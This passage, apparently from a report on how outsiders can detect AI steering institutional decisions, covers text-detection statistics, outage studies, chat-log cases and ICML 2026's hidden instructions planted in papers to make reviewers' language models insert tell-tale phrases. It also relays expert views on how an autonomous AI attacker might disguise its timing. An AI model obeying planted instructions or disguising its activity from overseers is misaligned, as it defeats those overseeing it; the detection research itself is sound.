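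If the system settles a quarter of the decisions (w = 25%), the correlation is only about 0.06. Two agencies would make the same choice 53% of the time instead of 50%, which nobody would notice. The effect is larger in the total across all sixty agencies. Over many such decisions, an average of thirty would say yes each time, but that number would typically vary by about eight in either direction, compared with about four if staff decided everything. Outsiders may be well placed to see this. Bollinger and colleagues point out that one vendor's AI system may serve hundreds of organisations, none of which can see what is happening at the others.

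Similarity is still weak evidence of steering, because shared forecasts, consultants and regulations also make agencies choose alike. The investigator would need to know how similar the agencies were before they had AI, and which of them share a supplier. Comparing agencies that share a supplier with those that don't could still fail to reveal steering, because models from different suppliers often behave alike. Affonso found that all 25 models tested played competitive and coordination games in much the same way and differed mainly in how much they cooperated.

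#### Hedge funds that use AI

The best evidence from real institutions suggests that those driven by AI are less alike than others. Chen, Sialm and Xu's study of AI-driven hedge funds, summarised in NBER's September 2026 *Digest*, found that the average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy. An investigator who treated similar returns as a sign of AI would therefore have suspected the wrong funds.

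The economists used a language model to read the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US funds, and counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and generate trading signals. Unlike the hedge fund reliance measure, this method doesn't infer AI use from a fund's behaviour, so it avoids circular reasoning. But it relies on what funds say about themselves, so it would miss funds that kept their AI secret and include funds that exaggerated their use of it.

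The result also doesn't rule out that a shared model could make institutions more similar. The data begin in 2005, long before funds could all consult the same chatbot. NBER's summary concludes that AI-driven funds follow diverse approaches, and a fund that builds its own system has a strong incentive to make it different from its rivals'. Sixty coastal agencies that license one product lack that incentive, because they aren't competing to find something the others have missed. Similarity is therefore better seen as a possible sign of a shared supplier than as a sign of AI.

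### What security experts trust

Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts, one each in cybersecurity, security threats and AI safety, which kinds of behaviour would best distinguish an AI system acting on its own from one that a person was directing.

All three experts doubted that timing was a reliable sign. Attackers already randomise their delays to look human, and an AI system could act only during office hours. It might not need to disguise its timing, since a system with no deadline could split a large task into ordinary steps and carry them out at an ordinary pace. The experts saw more promise in studying how a system makes decisions, but only across a whole operation, because a single step usually looks the same whether a person or an AI system chose it.

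The experts considered output the most reliable sign, especially excessive thoroughness. A human attacker disguising code might rewrite one function and rename a few variables, because more work would waste time, whereas an AI system might disguise the entire codebase. They also mentioned a mismatch between means and ends, such as a trivial target attacked with the sophistication of a government agency.

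For the coastal agency, the equivalent might be a 300-page comparison of options for replacing a footbridge. That would suggest the agency used AI, but the director could have chosen the bridge before asking for the comparison.

The experts were discussing cyber operations, not the strategies of companies or ministries, and nobody tested their judgements. Bollinger and colleagues say there was no confirmed fully autonomous AI attack to test them on. They also report that automated searches for unusual behaviour have a mixed record in cybersecurity, and that lists of known warning signs compiled by people have often worked better. Nobody yet has such a list for AI-steered institutions, because it would have to come from confirmed cases.

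## Examining what the institution writes and publishes

Outsiders can detect AI more easily in an institution's writing than in its choices. The Coastal Defence Agency makes only four strategic decisions a year, but it may publish thousands of words a week, and its archive shows how its staff wrote before chatbots existed. However, it is difficult to infer from AI use in the writing that AI is steering the strategy.

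Suppose tests show that a language model wrote the agency's two pages of reasons for leaving the eastern shore. The staff may have used it only as a ghostwriter. Evidence that the model also supplied content, such as the cost estimates or the argument for moving the villages, would be more significant, but only evidence that it shaped the choice itself would show steering.

A text that a person wrote can still express an AI system's decision. If a director adopts an AI system's recommendation and explains it in her own words, no detector of AI-written text should flag the result. Most participants in the Anthropic trial justified their choices with the AI agent's talking points.

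### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose they helped to write a share β of the documents in a large collection. If a word appears in a fraction p_human of documents written without AI and p_LLM of documents written with it, then the fraction of all documents that contain the word is

q = (1 − β)p_human + βp_LLM.

This is the same formula as for shared control of decisions, with words in place of choices. Here, though, outsiders can estimate the human baseline from documents published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

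*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives the word "these" as an example. Its frequency in abstracts from 2018 to 2022 suggests that 33% of abstracts would have contained it in December 2025 if nobody had used language models. The actual figure was 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human).

Nobody knows p_LLM exactly, but it can't exceed 100%, so β must be at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. If 80% of AI-assisted abstracts contained the word, β would be 0.17/0.47, or about 36%. The calculation assumes that people's own word use would have continued on its earlier trend. People who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high.

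In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the frequencies of many words to estimate what share of text was AI-written. They took documents from before ChatGPT, had a model reduce each to an outline, and then had it expand the outline into a new text. They counted how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions, then looked for the mixture of the two that best fitted newer documents. When they tested the method on human and AI texts blended in known proportions, the estimates were always within 3.3 percentage points of the truth, although for press releases they were consistently two or three points too high. The method can miss AI-written text that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound.

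These methods are more reliable for a collection than for a single document. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written documents and correctly flags 90% of AI-written ones. If AI wrote 100 documents in a collection of 1,000, the detector will flag about 135 of them, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly. An investigator who knows the error rates can calculate the share that AI wrote: (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 10%. But a person wrote a third of the flagged documents, and the investigator can't tell from the detector's results which ones those are.

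Even a crude marker can reveal a change across a large collection of documents. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the share of US congressional press releases with at least one unspaced em-dash rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025, after four stable years. The paper takes this as a sign of wider AI use, but not as a way to tell who wrote a particular release. A new Congress also took office that January, so some of the change could come from new staff with different writing habits.

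### The latest estimates

Company press releases have some of the highest estimates of AI use in writing, though the figures from Liang and colleagues end in September 2024. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran almost half a million more recent web pages through a detector made by the company Pangram. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) used another Pangram detector on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources.

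In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built their own detectors for written statements to the UK parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They trained each detector on 1,400 texts from before ChatGPT and 1,400 AI-written versions. The table's last column gives each method's result on texts from before ChatGPT, which is roughly its false positive rate.

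| Texts | Latest period | Share attributed to AI | Before ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 24% of text | 2–3% | Liang and colleagues |
| Company press releases on PR Newswire | September 2024 | 17% of text | 2–3% | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations country teams' press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 14% of text | 2–3% | Liang and colleagues |
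| Pages on .com sites | 2026 | About 10% of pages | About 1% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages on .gov sites | 2026 | About 1% of pages | 0.2–0.4% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| US government-related documents | To April 2026 | 5% of text | Near zero | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
| Chinese government-related documents | To April 2026 | 7% of text | Near zero | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
| Written statements to the UK parliament | To April 2026 | 2.1% of statements | 0.1% | Suvanto and colleagues |
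| Motions in the Swedish parliament | 2025–26 session | 6.5% of motions | 0.03% | Suvanto and colleagues |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because some methods estimate a share of text and others count whole documents. The web figures also include many pages older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

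Results can depend heavily on the unit of analysis. When Suvanto and colleagues flagged any text with at least one AI-like paragraph, the latest UK figure rose from 2.1% to 15.5%, and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 2.4%. They also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot", and found no text that disclosed the use of AI.

AI-written text is more relevant to strategy when it appears in documents close to policymaking. Atkinson and O'Bryan found no sign of it in releases from the White House science office or in AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The highest US scores came from an army journal and from news about military research. The highest-scoring Chinese sources included two that are closer to policymaking than these, the internet regulator and the science ministry.

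That contrast is weaker than it looks. The White House sample for 2026 contained only five documents. The Chinese regulator's sample mixed rules with news and commentary, and one document that the detector flagged as entirely AI-written was an essay praising a policy on digital services for foreign visitors. A model may have written the essay without influencing the policy. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that their measure may reflect how officials produce documents more than how senior policymakers use AI. They also note that little independent evidence exists on how well the detector works in Chinese. Pangram, which makes the detector, helped fund the study.

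### When mistakes reveal AI use

A mistake in a published document can show that AI supplied some of the content. In May 2025, a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. The Washington Post then found that the web addresses of some references contained a citation marker that OpenAI's software inserts.

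The White House blamed formatting problems. The health department corrected the references and said the substance of the report was unchanged, but neither confirmed that anyone had used AI. The marker is strong evidence that someone used AI, at least to find or format references. It is much weaker evidence that AI shaped the conclusions, since Kennedy had campaigned against food additives and the overuse of medicines for years before the report.

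In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a review, worth about A$440,000, of the Australian government's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used OpenAI's GPT-4o in part of the technical work.

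The Australian government said the review's recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method. The recommendations didn't depend on the false references, since they stayed the same after those were removed, but they could still have depended on other AI-assisted analysis. In that case, AI would still have steered the government only if ministers followed the recommendations.

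An error by Microsoft's Copilot was more closely connected to a decision. In November 2025, Maccabi Tel Aviv played a football match in Birmingham without its supporters, after West Midlands Police recommended giving them no tickets. The force's intelligence had cited an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to parliament that the force had used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that Copilot had generated the false claim.

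The false match therefore helped to justify the ban, but may not have caused it. The police inspectorate concluded that the force had tended to interpret new information as support for what it already believed (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). A force already inclined towards a ban might have recommended one without Copilot's error. In August, the police watchdog announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, who had left the force, and four others (IOPC, 2026).

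In other cases, the AI's phrasing reveals that it was used. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, describes a summary of an amendment to a US defence bill that accidentally included text from Anthropic's Claude. The congresswoman responsible, Anna Paulina Luna, defended her staff's use of AI. The leftover text shows that Claude helped with the summary, but not that it influenced the amendment.

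Known cases are also a biased sample, because careless users are the easiest to catch and may not represent everyone else. Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, made this point about propaganda accounts that had posted a chatbot's refusal messages by mistake. An institution that checks its references will rarely appear among the known cases, however closely it follows its AI system's advice.

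### Chat logs

Conversations with a chatbot are better evidence than published documents because they show what someone asked, what the chatbot advised and when. In March 2025, New Scientist magazine used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. His department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

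The question about small businesses concerned policy in his own area, so the answer could have influenced him. The logs alone show that he consulted an AI system, but not whether it steered his policy. To find that out, an investigator would also need to know what his officials had already told him and whether his policy changed afterwards.

Local officials have released larger collections. In August 2025, the US broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State. Staff had used ChatGPT for letters, emails and policy documents. Logs like these can show whether staff asked it to polish a finished letter or to propose a policy, which may be impossible to tell from the final text.

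#### Krafton's takeover plan

A lawsuit has produced an unusually clear record of AI advice on a strategic decision. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio's later revenue was high enough and agreed to leave the studio's two founders and its chief executive in control in the meantime. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, Krafton's finance team forecast in 2025 that the extra payment would be $191.8 million in its base case. Krafton's chief executive feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover".

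According to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger's *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Krafton's lawyers then warned the chief executive that dismissing the studio's leaders for misconduct would not cancel the payment. He turned to a chatbot, which also told him the payment would be difficult to cancel, but suggested a task force to renegotiate the deal or take over the studio. It also wrote a plan that included locking the studio out of its publishing platform and preparing a legal defence. Krafton followed most of these recommendations and dismissed the three leaders on 1 July 2025.

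In March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract, and it restored the studio's chief executive to his job. Fortune (2026) identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT and quotes the judge's finding that Krafton's chief executive had used it "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy".

The logs show that the chatbot supplied much of the plan's content and probably influenced what Krafton did. The chief executive already wanted to avoid the payment before he consulted it, so the goal did not come from the chatbot. In the terms used earlier, this looks more like steering through an AI system than steering by one. It is unclear how much would have changed without the chatbot. He might have found a human adviser with a similar plan or accepted his lawyers' warning.

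Outsiders could not have learned this from Krafton's conduct in July 2025. Its dismissal letters gave only one reason, that the studio's leaders intended to release a game too early. The advice became public only because the studio's side sued, and the chief executive admitted to deleting some of the relevant logs, so the record was still incomplete.

### Contracts, job advertisements and company filings

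Where logs are unavailable, procurement notices can show what an institution wanted an AI system to do. A contract for software to summarise planning objections suggests routine use. If the coastal agency asked for a system to rank flood defence options for its director, it would at least have planned to use AI for strategy. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite procurement records from late 2025 in which the Chinese military asked for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but they note that such records measure formal adoption better than everyday use. Staff may ignore a system the institution has bought, or use a free chatbot that appears in no contract.

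Job advertisements have the same limits. A request for "experience with AI tools" reveals almost nothing. The most useful advertisement would be for a job checking an AI system's recommendations, because it might show whether the person hired can reject them.

Companies also discuss AI in reports to investors, but most of these passages don't report actual use. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined 26,279 passages about AI in US filings by large companies, classifying them with a language model and using a check of 1,000 passages to correct the model's errors. A passage counted as operational only if it stated that the company was already using AI for a particular purpose. The share that did so fell from about 26% in 2017–2022 to 13% in 2023–2025. Reports of actual use rose 3.3-fold relative to the number of filings, but other talk about AI grew faster. An investigator who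 counted mentions of AI would therefore greatly overestimate the growth in reported use. Even a report of actual use may concern a task like sorting customer requests, which is far from strategy.

### What leaders say about consulting AI

Some leaders volunteer that they consult chatbots. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used them for a second opinion. Han reports that the US senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as public health insurance. President Donald Trump has said that he uses AI but declined to explain how. These accounts show that some leaders use AI, but they depend on what each leader remembers and wants to reveal.

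A dispute in South Korea shows how little a leader's own account can settle. On 21 October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung published a post on X titled "I asked Gemini", which included answers from Google's chatbot. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) explains that Lee was defending his decision to have the heads of two investigative bodies attend cabinet meetings. The head of one, the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, had attended the day before the post. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. According to the chatbot's response, excluding the two heads would conflict with the law that places their organisations under the president's authority.

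The argument soon turned from the investigators to the chatbot. One opposition politician asked why the country should not "just replace the president with Gemini". Others asked Gemini their own questions and got answers that supported their side, including a warning that attendance could damage confidence in the investigators' independence. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting a biased answer by asking a biased question. As with the tariff formula, a match between a decision and a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the chatbot steered the decision when a different prompt could have produced the opposite answer.

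Two days after Lee's post, the Korean news service AJP published an article on whether a president could consult an "AI oracle". Its reporter asked the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson wrote in her full reply, in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), that there was no simple way to monitor for good use. She recommended surrounding powerful people with others who can hold them to account.

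Lee's office said he had used Gemini to check the law, not to decide how to govern. The dates give this some support. Yi reports that Lee had been calling since January for the investigators to attend. His office also said he had made the same argument publicly at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, eight days before the post (박, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐…”*, in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo). The Gemini answers he published therefore probably justified a decision he had already made. He could still have consulted Gemini privately earlier, and only his chat logs could show whether he did.

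## Using outages, supplier changes and planted inputs as tests

Chat logs are rarely public, but outsiders can sometimes see what an institution does when its AI system stops working. If the Coastal Defence Agency's staff carry on using their own judgement, their decisions during the outage show how they act without the AI. This is stronger evidence than consistent choices or AI-sounding prose, which could also come from a strict director or a consultant's template. Those influences would continue during an outage. If the agency's conduct changes when the system goes down and changes back when it returns, there are few explanations other than the system's influence.

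An outage is a useful natural experiment only if it meets two conditions. First, it must affect decisions only through AI. In November 2025 a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. An agency that slowed down that day might have done so because it lost some other service. Second, staff must have no substitute at hand. If they switch to a rival chatbot within minutes, the outage will appear to have no effect, even though AI may still be steering the agency.

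For an outage to work as a test, staff also have to make decisions while the system is down. If they wait, outsiders learn that the agency depends on the system but not what people would have decided alone. Researchers with inside access can question staff directly. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries through four days without language models and then gave interviews. Outsiders see only the decisions, and the staff who made them may already have picked up the system's habits.

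### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Economists have used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the economists' university, the three studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and checked news reports to make sure that no other services had failed at the same times. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

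The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently.

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied only retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves), using 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that lasted 101 minutes on average. The study compared each share's trading in every five-minute interval of an outage with its trading in the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Across 2,340 shares, retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages and the number of trades was 6.3% lower.

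The outages seem to meet the first condition. OpenAI's incident reports pointed to a cause for 11 of them, such as software bugs and power failures at data centres, and none of these causes had a plausible link to the stock market. Excluding outages that coincided with major economic announcements hardly changed the results. In a placebo test that dated each outage a day earlier, neither measure fell significantly, though one came fairly close (t = −1.64, compared with about −2.4 for the real outages). The second condition is more doubtful because some investors probably switched to Gemini or Claude. The study therefore treats its estimates as lower bounds.

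A fall in trading shows that investors depended on ChatGPT, but not that it changed what they wanted to buy or sell. The study also has some evidence on that, because share prices moved together less during outages. The strongest common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at the matched times. The study's explanation is that ChatGPT normally gives many investors similar signals. An investigator could look for the same effect among the sixty coastal agencies. If their choices became less alike whenever a shared supplier failed, common forecasts and regulations would not explain the change, because those would still be in place.

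LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that deals with substitution more directly. The paper examines how share prices reacted to news during outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The three account for nearly 80% of language model use. It separates severe outages at one provider from those that hit several at once, when investors had fewer alternatives.

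All this research measures dependence on AI across a whole market by adding up the trades of a great many investors. Without data on individual accounts, He notes, nobody can connect one investor's use of ChatGPT to that investor's trades. An earlier version of Cheng, Lin and Zhao's paper did include a measure for individual companies, but it shows how much the trading in a company's shares depends on AI, which could be high even if the company's managers have never used a chatbot.

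Investigators now have more outages to study. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the analytics company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of those days and ChatGPT for two, so most of these outages probably left users with a working alternative.

### Testing one agency

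Suppose the coastal agency also rules on applications to build near the shore. It normally averages 40 rulings a day, with a standard deviation of 8. Over ten days when its AI system was down, it averaged 34. The standard error of a ten-day average is 8/√10, or about 2.5, so the gap of six rulings is about 2.4 standard errors. If the days are independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

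The agency's output therefore seems to depend on AI. That doesn't mean AI sets the direction of its rulings, because staff may use the system only to find precedents and write up their reasons.

To test for steering, the investigator must look at what the agency decided. Suppose it normally refuses 30% of applications, but refused 129 (38%) of the 340 it ruled on during the outage. That gap is 3.2 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the agency also issued 60 fewer rulings than usual. If staff had put off 60 easy approvals until the system came back, the refusal rate would have risen to 35% without anyone judging a case differently, and chance could easily explain the other three points. The investigator should therefore check how the agency later ruled on the delayed applications.

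This test works because the agency issues hundreds of rulings. It makes strategic decisions rarely, and a board that has debated a sea wall for months can wait out a two-hour chatbot outage, so tests of strategy need longer interruptions.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT, which stayed unavailable there for about four weeks. The ban is a useful natural experiment because the regulator's concerns were unrelated to how Italian institutions were performing, and people elsewhere in Europe kept their access.

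Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used the ban to study financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Text detection suggested that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. They also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same company. This is a particularly good comparison because only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT.

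The ban's effect on share prices is harder to interpret. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of a working paper by the same economists, reports that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. Investors may have expected those companies to work less efficiently without ChatGPT. They may also have feared further regulation, in which case the ban would have affected share prices in a second way and the first condition would not hold.

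Studies of programmers have found different effects from the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* followed more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two business days before recovering. It also examined Google searches and the use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, for signs that people were getting round the ban. Output could have recovered because the programmers had found a substitute or because they could manage without AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes another study of the ban, which found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of programmers' output, but an improvement among the less experienced.

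Evidence about investors' portfolios bears more closely on whether AI steers people's choices. Even-Tov and others (2025) found that the ChatGPT ban made holdings more correlated across investors and portfolios more volatile, but did not affect abnormal performance. Losing ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed the mix of investments people held as well as how much they traded.

None of these studies concerns an institution's strategy, and four weeks is a short time to observe one. An agency that makes four strategic decisions a year would have about a 30% chance of making one during the ban. Sixty such agencies would make about 18 decisions in total, and some of those would follow advice that their AI systems gave before the ban.

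### When one model replaces another

A change of model can reveal steering even if the institution is never without AI. The best tests are changes the institution doesn't schedule, such as when a supplier retires a model or a government bars a supplier. An agency that switches voluntarily may have changed its aims first, which could also explain a change in its strategy.

Suppose the agency's old model recommended retreat in 90% of cases and its replacement recommends it in 50%. After the switch, the agency's rate of choosing retreat falls from 45% to 35%. The recommendation rate fell by 40 points and the agency's rate by 10, so under the mixture formula the system determines about a quarter of the decisions. The investigator doesn't need to know how often the staff would have chosen retreat on their own, because that rate cancels out as long as their preferences and their willingness to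 follow the system stay the same.

The calculation requires a record of the old model's advice, so the investigator should store its answers before the supplier withdraws it. It also requires the two models to disagree, which they may well do, because a model's strategic style can change sharply between versions. But the agency could rewrite its instructions to the new model until it gave much the same advice as the old one, and the investigator would then learn nothing from the switch. A new supplier may also bring new consultants and procedures, which could change decisions by themselves.

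Sample size is again a problem, because the coastal agency would need about 65 years to make enough decisions to confirm a ten-point fall. Sixty agencies that lost the same model on the same day would together need about 13 months, or longer if their choices were correlated.

### Hidden phrases at a machine learning conference

Instead of waiting for an outage, outsiders can sometimes use a planted input, which is text placed in a document so that an AI system reading it will leave a recognisable trace in its output. The organisers of ICML 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences, used planted inputs to find out whether reviewers were breaking a ban on using AI.

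ICML assigned each reviewer one of two policies. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that every reviewer under the ban had either asked for it or said that either policy was acceptable.

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's file for any language model reading it to include both phrases in its review. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers found the planted phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the 506, who had been reviewing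 as a condition of submitting their own work.

False positives are rare because the organisers chose the phrases at random. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the test, and prove in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that its error rate doesn't depend on how people write. A detector that looks for AI-like style, by contrast, may repeatedly flag someone who happens to write that way. If a human-written review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they include both of the phrases drawn for that paper is about 1 in 320 million. Even if all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban were like this, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 6,000. Agarwal and colleagues put the actual figure at 1 in 10,000. Someone also checked each match by hand in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

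However, the test missed far more AI use than it found. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the test's results with an anonymous survey and with the Pangram detector's output for a sample of reviews.

| Measure | AI banned | Some AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
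| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The last row covers only reviewers who were assigned their policy at random. Pangram can mistake polished human writing for AI output, and the people who answered the survey may not be typical. But where some AI use was allowed, reviewers had little reason to hide it. Nine in ten said they had used a language model, while the test flagged about one review in 34. The test could catch only reviewers who gave the paper's file to a model and then used the model's wording, so it would miss someone who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem. Models that failed to follow the planted instruction explain little of the gap. If 80% of them followed it, the 795 flagged reviews would imply a total of only about 1,000 reviews written that way.

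### Who judged the papers

A planted phrase in a review shows that a model processed the paper and that some of the model's output reached the review. It doesn't show who decided the score, because the reviewer may have chosen it and used the model only to write the text. Agarwal and colleagues say they aren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The organisers removed 51 reviewers because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews. *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these people had probably outsourced the intellectual work. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the test would also flag reviewers who repeatedly used a chatbot only to write their reviews, not to judge the papers.

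A randomised experiment at the same conference provides better evidence about judgement. Kim and colleagues report that, among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the conference moved 1,686 at random to reviewers under the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. It accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. A second comparison used 940 papers that each had reviews under both policies, from reviewers assigned to a policy at random. The average scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points.

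The experiment can't establish whether AI changed only how people wrote their reviews or also what they decided, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram estimated that AI involvement differed by only 13 percentage points between the two randomised groups. The data are compatible with a difference in average score of up to 0.07 points either way. If a difference of that size came entirely from the additional 13% of reviews, AI could have raised or lowered their scores by about half a point each.

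Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. AI might have persuaded some reviewers to support papers they would have rejected, and others to do the reverse, without changing the 27% acceptance rate. One surveyed reviewer admitted that they had perhaps sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI-generated reviews at another leading AI conference gave scores one point higher on average. But the reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Reviewers in a hurry may be both more generous and more likely to use a chatbot, in which case their scores would have been higher anyway.

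### The dispute over hidden text

ICML's test and a similar one at NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, angered some researchers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that the trap "presumes bad faith", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Another reviewer, Sara Atito, argued that using such tests blames reviewers for deeper problems with peer review. Zhengzhong Tu told Nature that ICML's policy "will only demotivate all the reviewers", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *ICML Rejects 497 Papers After Catching Reviewers Using AI Through Hidden Watermarks*.

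The tests can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text, and withdrew his objection only after finding similar text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers. A paper rejected at ICML could have had co-authors who followed every rule.

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. The organisers' main defence is that they penalised only people who had explicitly agreed not to use AI.

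They have also had to explain why they could hide instructions in papers when ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors "any attempts at prompt injection". Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the previous year's conference that called hidden text misconduct if it tries to obtain a good review, but acceptable if it only detects AI use. In February 2026 ICML added that it would not penalise authors whose hidden text only tried to detect AI use by reviewers.

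That distinction limits what outsiders can ethically learn about steering from a planted input. If a residents' group adds a harmless hidden phrase to its response to the coastal agency's consultation, and the phrase appears in the agency's published reasons, the group learns that an AI system read its response and helped to write the reasons. To find out whether the system steers the agency, the group would have to plant text that pushed the system towards higher walls and see whether the decision changed. That would be an attempt to manipulate a public decision, and if it worked, it could leave the eastern villages unsafe.

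Even the harmless version would be harder to justify than ICML's test, because ICML was checking whether its own reviewers had followed a rule they accepted. The agency's staff may be free to use AI and have made no promise to the residents. Someone with authority inside the agency could test for steering more safely by withholding the system's advice from some decisions.

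## Weighing the evidence and wording the finding

Outsiders can't make the Coastal Defence Agency withhold its AI system's advice from its staff, so they will usually have to build a case from several weaker signs. Suppose an investigator finds that the agency now responds to long surveys almost as quickly as to short ones, that its choices match a model's advice more often than they used to, and that its decisions have become unusually consistent. How much these signs prove depends on how often they occur at agencies that AI doesn't steer.

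### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival explanation. A guideline from ENFSI (2024), the European network of forensic science institutes, applies this measure to every forensic discipline. A ratio of 1 means that the finding doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

For the coastal agency, the invented figures might be:

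| Finding | Probability if AI steers | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster responses to long surveys | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| More matches with a model's advice | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Unusual consistency | 60% | 30% | 2 |

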